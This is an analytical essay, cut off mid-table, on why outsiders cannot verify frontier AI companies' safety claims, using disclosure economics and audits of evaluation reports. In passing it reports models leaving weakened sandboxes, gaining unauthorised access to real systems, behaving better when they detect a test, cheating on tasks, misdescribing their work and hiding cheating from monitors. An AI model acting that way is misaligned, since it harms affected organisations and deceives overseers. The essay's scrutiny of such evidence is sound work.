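# Unverifiable claims of internal safety progress by frontier AI companies

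## What is an unverifiable claim of safety progress?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish statements about the safety of each new model. Some of these concern alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Others concern interpretability, which means examining a model's internals to find out what it is computing. A safety claim is a company's statement that a model, method or practice reduces or bounds the risk from its AI. The claim is unverifiable if outsiders cannot test it with the evidence and access they have been given.

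Calling a claim unverifiable means that people outside the company cannot currently test it. It is not an accusation. A claim that outsiders could not test in June becomes testable in August if the company releases its logs.

Most safety claims reach the public in a system card or a risk report. A system card is published with a model and describes its testing and safeguards. A risk report argues that the risk from a company's models is at a stated level. Both can be detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models on eight numbered claims. But Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in that system card, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and readers see what Anthropic chose to report. *Frontier AI Auditing*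 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, or shows whether the results carry over to other settings or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

### Five things companies claim

Companies make at least five different sorts of safety claim, and different evidence would settle each. Anthropic made all five in 2026.

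The first claim is that a training method works. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, relays the company's statement that the most severe incidents all involved earlier versions of the model, "before the most effective training interventions". This implies that the interventions caused the improvement. To test that, an outsider would want the model from before and after the training, and ideally a third version that had all the same training except the intervention in question.

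Other claims are about what an interpretability tool has revealed. In November Anthropic reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness (a model's recognition that it may be under evaluation). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that a score that high means readouts from inside the model connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Nobody can repeat that measurement without access to the model's internals.

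Claims about evaluation results are more familiar. For example, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Someone with access to the benchmark and the model could rerun the test.

Claims about resources and procedures look modest but are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The reliability of that figure depends on how much of the model's work the monitoring covered and how much misbehaviour it missed. Customers can't learn either from using the product.

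The last kind of claim is that overall risk is low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Three weeks earlier, in the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low", citing recent incidents, so these ratings do sometimes become less favourable to the company. A rating like this is a judgement based on many pieces of evidence, and a reader may not know what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, calls such ratings "ultimately a function of vibes" and asks what higher number on the biology tests would have crossed the threshold. He tentatively agrees that misalignment risk is low, but questions how anyone would find out if it were not. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra similarly holds that company claims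 are often too imprecise to verify.

### How far an outsider can check

Checkability comes in degrees. A rough scale, from least to most:

1. Bare assertion. Anthropic says that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.
2. Summary figure. In early testing of the same model, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1.
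3. Described method. The company explains how it got the number. Anthropic's test-awareness score came with a definition of what it measured and an account of what each band of the 1–10 scale means.
4. Access for a chosen evaluator. A third-party evaluator, meaning an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its evidence, sees things that the public does not.
5. Released data or code. Anyone can run the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, raised the target score and ran Fable 5.2 on it.
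6. Independent replication. Someone without ties to the company repeats the test, or builds an equivalent one, and compares the results.

The first two examples show how the meaning of a number can depend on an assertion. Blocks might fall by 55% because the safeguards stopped refusing harmless requests, or because they started letting dangerous ones through. Only the unsupported assertion about robustness rules out the second explanation, and that is the part of the claim outsiders are least able to test.

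A described method is useful because it lets people find faults without any access, although this is not the same as checking the result. Working only from the text of the system card, cheema pointed out that its wording left the prevalence of test awareness unclear and that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Access for a chosen evaluator varies so much that readers learn little from the phrase alone. METR, an independent group that evaluates frontier models, assessed how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access to the model. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final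 text. METR worked on the same terms for Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). This is real scrutiny, but much of the evidence came from Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest.

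Whether a claim is verifiable is separate from whether it is true. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. Anyone with the full set of transcripts could check that count, but it was too low. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company found these transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. A much wider search, of some 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents as severe.

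That fourth incident is also an example of the opposite case, a true claim that readers could not verify. A Claude model had broken into one more real system than anyone had reported, and for months no reader of Anthropic's publications could have established this. A favourable claim, such as the monitoring figure of under 0.01%, may also be exactly right even though readers cannot verify it.

### One figure, worked through

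The release of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 came with an unusually clear safety claim. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) described the claim that the model showed a lower tendency to escape sandboxes in controlled tests. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. Pogorelec's article reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released in June, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

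Quoted like that, the claim is a summary figure. A reader who wanted to check it would look for answers to four questions in the system card's section on sandbox escapes.

Readers would need to know what the scenarios were, because a rate over many different situations is better evidence of a model's general behaviour than a rate over small variations on one. They would also need to know whether all three models faced the same set and, more importantly, whether Anthropic had trained the newer model on similar situations. If it had, the low rate might show only that the model had learned those situations.

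To interpret the 3.1% figure, readers need to know how Anthropic graded the runs, including whether reading a file counted as using it and whether a failed attempt counted. If an AI model did the grading, its error rate matters too, especially for a figure this low. Grading mistakes are easy to make in either direction. When peralice skimmed the Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the runs looked like false alarms. A closer look showed that the grader was right and that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions.

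The number of runs can be partly inferred from the rounded percentages. If the three models had equal numbers of runs, and each percentage is a simple share of them, then 3.1% and 3.3% can both occur only with at least 359 runs (11 cases against 12). For 11 cases in 359, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 5.4%. On those assumptions, the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be chance, while the drop from 39% is far too large to be. But 359 runs could be 359 different scenarios or a dozen scenarios repeated thirty times each, and the second would be much weaker evidence about new situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by contrast, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The sample is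 small, with an interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but readers can calculate that interval without guessing the number of runs.

The headline drop from 39% to 3.1% reveals least about whether the model suspected a test. An improvement that appears only when the model recognises a test would be worth much less than those figures suggest. In one of peralice's environments, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. peralice calls the work very tentative, and cheating on a task is not the same behaviour as leaving a sandbox, but the underlying model was the same.

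An ordinary outsider can't reliably repeat the test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, and that only approved organisations can use Mythos. An outsider could try the scenarios on Fable, but when Fable's safeguards block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, so part of the result might describe the wrong model. METR's evaluation does not provide this check either, since its agreement covered the model's ability to do AI research.

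### Why companies keep evidence back

Companies have four main reasons for withholding evidence. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny, but they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

The most obvious reason to withhold evidence is the risk of misuse. Evidence that a model can or cannot help with a biological weapon or a break-in may be useful to someone planning one, and so may the prompts that get past a safeguard. This reason applies to evaluation claims about dangerous abilities and to claims about how robust the safeguards are. It would also apply to the exact steps by which a model got out of a sandbox.

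The need to protect a company's own systems is a reason to withhold evidence mostly when the claim is about procedures. A full account of who can access a model's files and what the monitoring misses would help an intruder. Companies can still disclose some of this information. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, including a section on limitations.

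Commercial secrecy most affects claims that a training method works. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI on the June release, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Without those details, an outsider can test how the finished model behaves but cannot tell which part of the training caused that behavior. Interpretability claims are also hard to check, because doing so requires access to the model's internals, and companies sell access only through an interface that hides them.

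The fourth reason is the fear of speeding up rivals, including less careful ones. Anthropic used this argument in June about limits on a model rather than about evidence. According to a passage from the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which a commenter copied into Hacker News' *System Card* thread, the company had limited the model's help with building frontier AI to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". (The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models notes two days later that this described an initial version of the safeguards.) When applied to evidence, the argument again covers training methods, and also measurements of how much AI is speeding up a company's own research. It fits claims about alignment methods less well, because if a method really makes models safer, rivals' adopting it would be mostly good news, unless it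 also makes their models more capable.

A company can give any of these reasons for withholding the evidence behind a claim that overall risk is low, but none of them explains why it would not say what result would have changed the rating.

The reasons also justify withholding only some of the information behind the sandbox figure. They could cover the details of the weakened sandbox and the transcripts of successful escapes. There is a decent case for withholding the scenarios too, since developers can train for a published test and Brundage and colleagues want audit criteria protected against gaming. But attackers would gain nothing, and competitors very little, from knowing the number of runs, the grading rule, the grader's error rate and the share of runs in which the model suspected it was being tested.

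## How far should a company's word alone change an outsider's mind?

Suppose a company announces that a new alignment method works, but releases nothing that would let anyone check. An outsider should probably believe in the method a little more than before. How much more depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the company would make this announcement if the method works, divided by the chance that it would make the same announcement if the method doesn't.

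In an example with invented numbers, an outsider starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company's safety method works. The company would announce success with probability 0.9 if the method works and 0.6 if it does not. In 1,000 cases like this, 300 of the methods work, and the company announces success for 270 of them. The other 700 do not work, and the company announces success for 420 of those. So 270 of the 690 announcements are true, and an outsider who hears one should raise their confidence from 30% to about 39%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5.

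Now suppose the company would announce success for a useless method with probability only 0.1. It then makes 70 false announcements alongside the 270 true ones. The likelihood ratio is 9, and the outsider's confidence rises from 30% to about 79%. (The general rule is that the odds after the announcement equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Odds of 3 to 7 become 4.5 to 7 in the one case and 27 to 7 in the other.)

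Identical announcements about the same method can deserve different levels of trust, depending on what the company would have said if the method had failed. The false-announcement rate is the chance that a company would announce success for a useless method. Lying raises this rate, but so does sincerely misreading results, or running many tests and publishing the one that went well. An outsider has to estimate the combined effect of all three, though arguments about whether to trust a company tend to focus on whether its people are honest.

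### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when lying would be no harder for the speaker, and no more heavily penalized, than telling the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model, in which a better-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender reports only which broad range the truth falls in.

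Suppose a model's true safety is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. Outsiders want to believe the truth, and the company wants them to believe a figure 0.1 higher. Outsiders can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. But the company can credibly report one of two grades, with the border at 0.3. Outsiders who hear the lower grade estimate 0.15, the middle of its range, and those who hear the upper grade estimate 0.65. A company whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Companies below the border prefer the lower grade, and companies above it prefer the upper one. If the company wants to inflate the figure by 0.25 or more, its reports carry no information.

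Companies' overall risk ratings, such as Anthropic's "low" and "very low", are also coarse. That may be because staff are unsure, not for strategic reasons. But the model suggests that outsiders would learn little by asking a company for a finer rating without more evidence behind it.

Cheap talk is least informative when the speaker wants the same reaction no matter what is true. *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT teaching slides (Wolitzky, 2024), explains that every equilibrium is then uninformative, so the receiver learns nothing from the message (its likelihood ratio is 1) and rightly ignores it. A company launching a product is close to this case, since it wants customers and regulators to think the product is safe whether or not it is. But the people who run AI companies would also suffer from a catastrophe, and because of that shared interest, their words may carry some information.

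### What makes a signal costly

A costly signal is a statement or act that would cost the speaker more if the claim were false. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four types:

| Type | When the sender pays | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | A commitment to test and evaluate models |
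| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though later conduct can offset them | Investment in more interpretable models |

The brief is mainly about how a government or company can show that it means to keep a promise. Many safety claims are about facts rather than intentions, and spending a lot of money does not make them true. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* distinguishes the cost of lying, which varies with what the sender knows to be true, from burning money, which costs every sender the same. A large testing facility is closer to burned money, because it costs the same to build whether or not the company's alignment method works. An outsider can reasonably conclude from it that the company takes testing seriously, or at least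 that it has a lot of money.

The same problem affects an example the brief takes from Anthropic, which held back its model Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief treats the delay as an installment cost that Anthropic could not recover later. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue to avoid a rush, but it is hardly evidence about whether Claude was safe.

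A company can tie its hands on factual claims as well as promises, meaning that it will suffer if the claim is false or the promise is broken, so long as somebody will be able to check. A company that states in advance what an independent tester will find has something to lose if the tester finds something else. Without the tester, it risks little by making the statement. Similarly, OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment tied the company's hands only to the extent that outsiders could see where the computing power went.

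### Statements against interest

People tend to believe a company more readily when it reports something embarrassing, and they are right to, because companies have little reason to invent failures. Suppose a company would publish a certain kind of failure with probability 0.2 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't. The company would hide four out of five such failures, but a report of one would still have a likelihood ratio of 20. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) disclosed that Google had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning in a training run. The share of the model's cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during that run, according to the safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

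Admissions vary in how much they hurt the company, though. Google's run was small and was not part of any production model, so the company was not admitting a defect in a product it sells. An admission can even be good for business, because a company that warns its model is dangerously good at hacking is also advertising the model's ability. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

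In Ding's formal model of when AI laboratories disclose dangers, a laboratory may gain nothing from a warning except a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. If it still pays for verification and risks a rival speeding up, outsiders can infer that it expects the warning to reduce the danger on balance. Publicity or an outside reward for reporting weakens that inference by giving the laboratory another motive. This caveat clearly applies to Anthropic's April warning. The warning had a real safety purpose, since it came with a programme to help defenders patch their systems, but it also brought the company a great deal of attention.

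### Publishing the tests that went well

Selective disclosure means publishing favourable results and withholding the rest. It can make a useless method look good without anyone writing a false sentence.

Suppose each test of a useless method has a 5% chance of showing an apparent success through luck. The chance that 20 independent tests all show nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so a company that runs 20 tests has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If it publishes whatever appears to work, its false-announcement rate is 0.64, even if everyone at the company is sincere. That is slightly worse than the 0.6 in the opening example, where the announcement raised an outsider's confidence from 30% to 39%.

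How much a passed test should change an outsider's mind depends on how many tests the company ran. Suppose a method that works passes each test 80% of the time, and one that doesn't work passes 5% of the time. If the company named a single test in advance, ran it and passed, the likelihood ratio would be 0.8 divided by 0.05, or 16, and an outsider who had given the method a 30% chance of working should raise that to about 87%. If the company instead reported one pass in 20 attempts, the outsider should conclude that the method almost certainly doesn't work as described, since a working method should have passed about 16 times. A company that publishes the one pass and omits the other 19 attempts lets readers mistake its result for a pass on a single test named in advance.

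AI developers have plenty of opportunities to do this, and the "tests" don't have to be separate experiments. Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, points out that developers can choose among dozens of benchmarks, and that the prompts, the number of worked examples in them and the instructions about reasoning can all change a score substantially. Each combination gives a developer another chance at a favorable score.

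Chan also describes a test OpenAI ran after releasing GPT-4 to see whether the model helped people with five stages of making a biological weapon, from coming up with an idea to releasing the weapon. Experts with access to the model did better at all five stages, and students with access did better at three. According to Chan, the combined improvement was statistically significant. But OpenAI treated the five stages as separate tests, applied a significance threshold five times stricter, and reported no significant effect.

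Researchers who run many tests normally correct for this by requiring stronger evidence before they report an effect. That works well when they hope to find one. A company testing for danger hopes to find nothing, so a stricter threshold makes the result it wants easier to get. Readers who ask whether the company corrected for multiple tests also need to ask whether the correction made danger harder to detect.

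### When silence is bad news

If companies publish their good results, outsiders can try to learn from their silence. In the opening example, a company with a false-announcement rate of 0.6 makes its announcement in 69% of all cases. If it says nothing, an outsider's confidence should fall from 30% to about 10%. So when a company announces success very readily, outsiders learn little from an announcement and much more from its absence.

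Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a paper in 1981 on what outsiders should infer when a company withholds information. Suppose many companies have models with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each company can prove its score for free or say nothing, but it can't fake one. If they all stayed silent, outsiders would assume 0.5 for each, so every company above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so every company above 0.25 publishes too. This continues until only the worst companies have nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling. An outsider who accepts the argument should treat any missing result as the worst possible one.

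Outsiders can infer the most from an omission when the company obviously has the missing information and could easily publish it. For example, nobody can calculate a percentage of runs without knowing the total number of runs, and printing that number takes only a few characters. If a company leaves it out, the sensible guess is that the number is small or that somebody was careless.

In practice, people don't reason this way reliably. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of safety claims rarely get such feedback, because it can take months or years to discover what a company left out, if anyone ever does. That makes silence a better strategy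 for companies than the theory predicts. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), a study of hidden information in AI markets, finds a similar pattern in research on nutrition labels, where sellers of good products disclose voluntarily and sellers of bad ones often don't. It warns that AI developers can curate voluntary model cards and benchmark results in the same way.

### When silence is only mildly bad news

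Even perfectly sceptical outsiders should not always assume the worst of a silent company when disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Suppose the same companies have scores spread from 0 to 1, and publishing costs each of them 0.1 on that scale. A company with a score of 0.15 would be left with 0.05 if it published, so it does better by staying quiet among the other silent companies. In equilibrium, companies below 0.2 keep quiet, and outsiders correctly assume that a silent company is at about 0.1. If the cost is 0.3, companies below 0.6 keep quiet, and their average score is 0.3. If it is 0.5 or more, no company publishes and outsiders learn nothing from silence. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu suggests that this link between cost and silence could help explain why firms delay some reports, because the information becomes less sensitive over time and so less costly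 to release.

Ronald Dye's 1985 paper deals with a different gap, where outsiders may not know whether the evidence exists. A silent company might have a bad result, or it might never have run the test. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company ran it, and publishing is free. Then a company with a result below about 0.41 can hide among those that have no result, and outsiders who hear nothing should guess about 0.41, not much worse than the 0.5 they would have guessed beforehand. If they are 90% sure that the company ran the test, the figure falls to about 0.24. So a company with a bad result benefits from doubt about whether it ran the test.

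A company that pleads secrecy is relying on Verrecchia's argument when it says that publishing would be expensive, so outsiders should not think badly of it for keeping quiet. Publishing sometimes is expensive, but that only makes silence less damning. Even at a cost of 0.3, which is high, the silent companies have an average score of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for all companies. Silence is neutral only if the cost is so large that a company with excellent results would also have kept quiet.

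A company with a bad result would also make this plea, so outsiders have to judge for themselves how damaging it would be to publish each item. Releasing the prompts that defeat a safeguard is plausibly damaging. It is harder to see what a company loses by listing which tests it ran, even if it must withhold some results, and such a list would remove the doubt that Dye's argument depends on. A company that withholds the list as well is asking outsiders to accept both excuses.

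A company's secrecy would be less suspicious if the company did not decide alone what counts as secret. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI (2026)* describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators keep editorial control of a public report, while the company has a limited time to correct errors and request redactions. It compares this with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would let a company remove material that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If someone enforced that rule, a redaction would no longer be much evidence of a bad result.

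### When the most advanced companies say least

In the unravelling argument, the companies with the best models disclose their successes first, but in Ding's model, the laboratories with the most advanced AI withhold true warnings about dangers more often. When a laboratory publishes verifiable evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability, it helps defenders protect themselves. But a rival may infer from the warning that the laboratory has made progress, and may accelerate its own research. This hurts a laboratory with a valuable lead more than one without.

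In Ding's worked example, 20% of projects turn up evidence of a hazard. Among laboratories with such evidence, about 18% of the advanced ones publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. An outsider who hears no warning should therefore lower the probability of a hazard only from 20% to about 16%. These percentages depend on invented inputs and should not be treated as estimates. The direction of the difference between laboratories is still worrying, because it means the absence of a warning is least reassuring for the companies whose models matter most.

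Paying laboratories to speak up doesn't straightforwardly fix this. With a larger reward, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others publish in the example, but the rival accelerates after every warning, and an accident is more likely than if nobody could warn at all. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better. The rival then accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, down from 61% at the smaller reward, and about 31% of advanced laboratories report their findings in public or in private. This is good for safety, but an outsider who isn't on the confidential list will never see some of the most important reports.

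### The case for believing companies anyway

Companies know far more about their models than anyone else does. They also have reputations to protect and employ researchers who care about safety and would object to a falsehood. If these things keep false announcements rare, a company's word should change an outsider's mind a lot.

The argument from a company's knowledge is the weakest of these. In a cheap-talk model, the sender knows the truth exactly, but its words can still be uninformative because it may want outsiders to believe something false. Companies can also be wrong about themselves, as Anthropic was when it missed one break-in in its July count.

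A company's concern for its reputation makes its word more credible, but only where someone might discover a false claim. Suppose a company gains 10 from a false claim and would lose 100 if exposed. On average, it benefits from lying whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Legal penalties increase the loss but don't by themselves make exposure more likely. The chance of exposure may be quite high for a precise claim about a model that customers can use, but it could be close to zero for a claim about internal monitoring or a rating of "low" with no stated threshold. Companies in many industries have had reputations to protect, yet Brundage and colleagues observe that letting them grade "their own homework" has a checkered record.

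Staff are a better safeguard against fabrication than sceptics sometimes allow, because faking a result at an AI company would probably require the silence of several people who could easily get another job. Chan, who works on evaluations and is sceptical of press releases, thinks that fraud is rare and that specific claims about benchmark performance are almost always correct. When a company states a particular model's score on a named test, the false-announcement rate is probably nearer 0.1 than 0.6, and perhaps well below 0.1.

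But researchers who would refuse to sign a false number may not notice that a number has been left out, or may not think it's their job to object. Chan's example is about capabilities, but the same can happen with safety claims. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, it reported in a post that the model scored 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The score was real, but OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, while the competing models' scores came from tests without that help. A caption disclosed the prompting but obscured this difference. Without the prompting, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. The post also covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had reported for its competing model, Claude 3, and Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four. An employee checking the post for false statements could have found nothing to correct.

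## Do companies' published reports support their conclusions?

Anyone can check whether a report's conclusion follows from the results printed in it. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, checked recent reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. All three companies had said that at least some of their new models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. His main complaint was that they rarely explained why the scores, many of which looked high, supported that claim.

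### No stated danger level

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its model o3 is probably the clearest case. OpenAI gave o3 four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, meaning scores had little room left to rise. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially beat a baseline set by human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were "on the cusp" of doing so.

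OpenAI's conclusion may have been right. A model can beat experts at written questions and still be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. But OpenAI didn't make this or any other argument, and it didn't say what result it would count as a sign of danger if beating the experts wasn't one.

Google DeepMind published even less context for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It reported scores on six multiple-choice tests and didn't compare them with human performance. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, supplied the missing comparison. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had faced a harder version of the test, so that comparison flatters the model.)

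Reed and two colleagues compared three companies' reports with STREAM, a reporting standard they had all helped to write. It lists what readers need in order to judge a test of chemical or biological ability, such as the number of questions, the grading method and the experts' scores. The researchers chose the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. For most of the tests, two of the researchers independently judged which criteria the report met. All three then settled any disagreements and invited the companies to object.

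Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, including eight in full. But the good practices were scattered across different tests. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. One of these is to state what evidence would have falsified the company's conclusion, which Stein-Perlman had found missing for o3. This omission matters more than most because, without that information, readers can't tell how likely the company was to call a dangerous model safe.

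Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the reports on hacking. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say how many would be sufficient. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did generally better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no score. Since Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, Opus 4 must have done well. Google DeepMind's conclusion had better support. It also gave no threshold, but its models' scores were low enough to suggest that they weren't dangerous.

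### Tests that bring out too little

A low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort to get a high one. This effort, which researchers call elicitation, includes giving the model suitable tools, letting it reason before it answers, and fixing trivial problems such as answers in the wrong format. Real users will do these things, so a test that omits them underestimates what the model can do in practice.

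Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that the model couldn't do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Part of the evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 very roughly matches a human expert. In Anthropic's tests on a subset of these tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 and its predecessor scored 0.21. But METR had previously got the predecessor to score 0.51 on the same subset. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, a difference ten times as large as the 0.03 Anthropic measured between the two models.

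Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. There may have been a good reason for that, but Anthropic didn't give readers enough information to tell. If METR's figure is closer to what the older model could do, then the score of 0.24 is poor evidence about the newer model's limits.

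The number of attempts can matter even more. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72. A model that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries, which is very useful to anyone who can recognise a good answer. Anthropic had once planned to allow ten tries because it thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily, but it then gave its models one try at AI research tasks, as OpenAI did.

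Meta correctly concluded that its model wasn't a dangerous hacker, but its tests hadn't shown this. When other researchers repeated some of the tests and let the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

The format of a test's questions can hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, which asks for every correct answer. Reed and colleagues note that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. This was hardly concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation. But a reader of OpenAI's report would have thought that virology skills had stopped improving.

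Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking the examples of poor elicitation, but says companies publish too little for a systematic survey. The STREAM comparison supports that explanation, since none of the three reports fully described the elicitation for even one of its tests.

### Who tested, and on what terms

Readers also need to know who ran a test, who paid for it and how much access the testers had. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of context in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They scored each report on nine components, giving each component 2 points for comprehensive coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 if it was missing.

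The 20 reports averaged 0.86. They scored highest on their limitations (1.30) and on what they had evaluated (1.25). They scored far lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on the integrity of the process (0.15), which includes how the testers were chosen and paid. Only 3 reports covered this, and they mostly described the people who provided human baselines, not the evaluators. No report stated what change to the model would make its findings out of date.

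These scores use a crude scale and measure reporting, not the quality of the testing. A report could get full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. Outside evaluators did no better than companies on integrity, and all seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored 0. Of the 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues also reviewed, only eight asked for disclosures about integrity and only two about access.

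### When safeguards replaced the argument from weakness

In 2025 the companies changed their case for safety in biology. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, but that safeguards kept the risk down. The companies no longer had to explain away high scores, but their case now depended on the safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman's follow-up, lists two things a company must then do. It must stop dangerous people from misusing the model through its own service, and it must stop them from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

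The companies' published evidence varied a lot:

| Company | Evidence on blocking misuse | Evidence on preventing theft |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reasonable plan and decent evidence that its filters are robust | A claim of protection against most attackers, with many insiders excluded |
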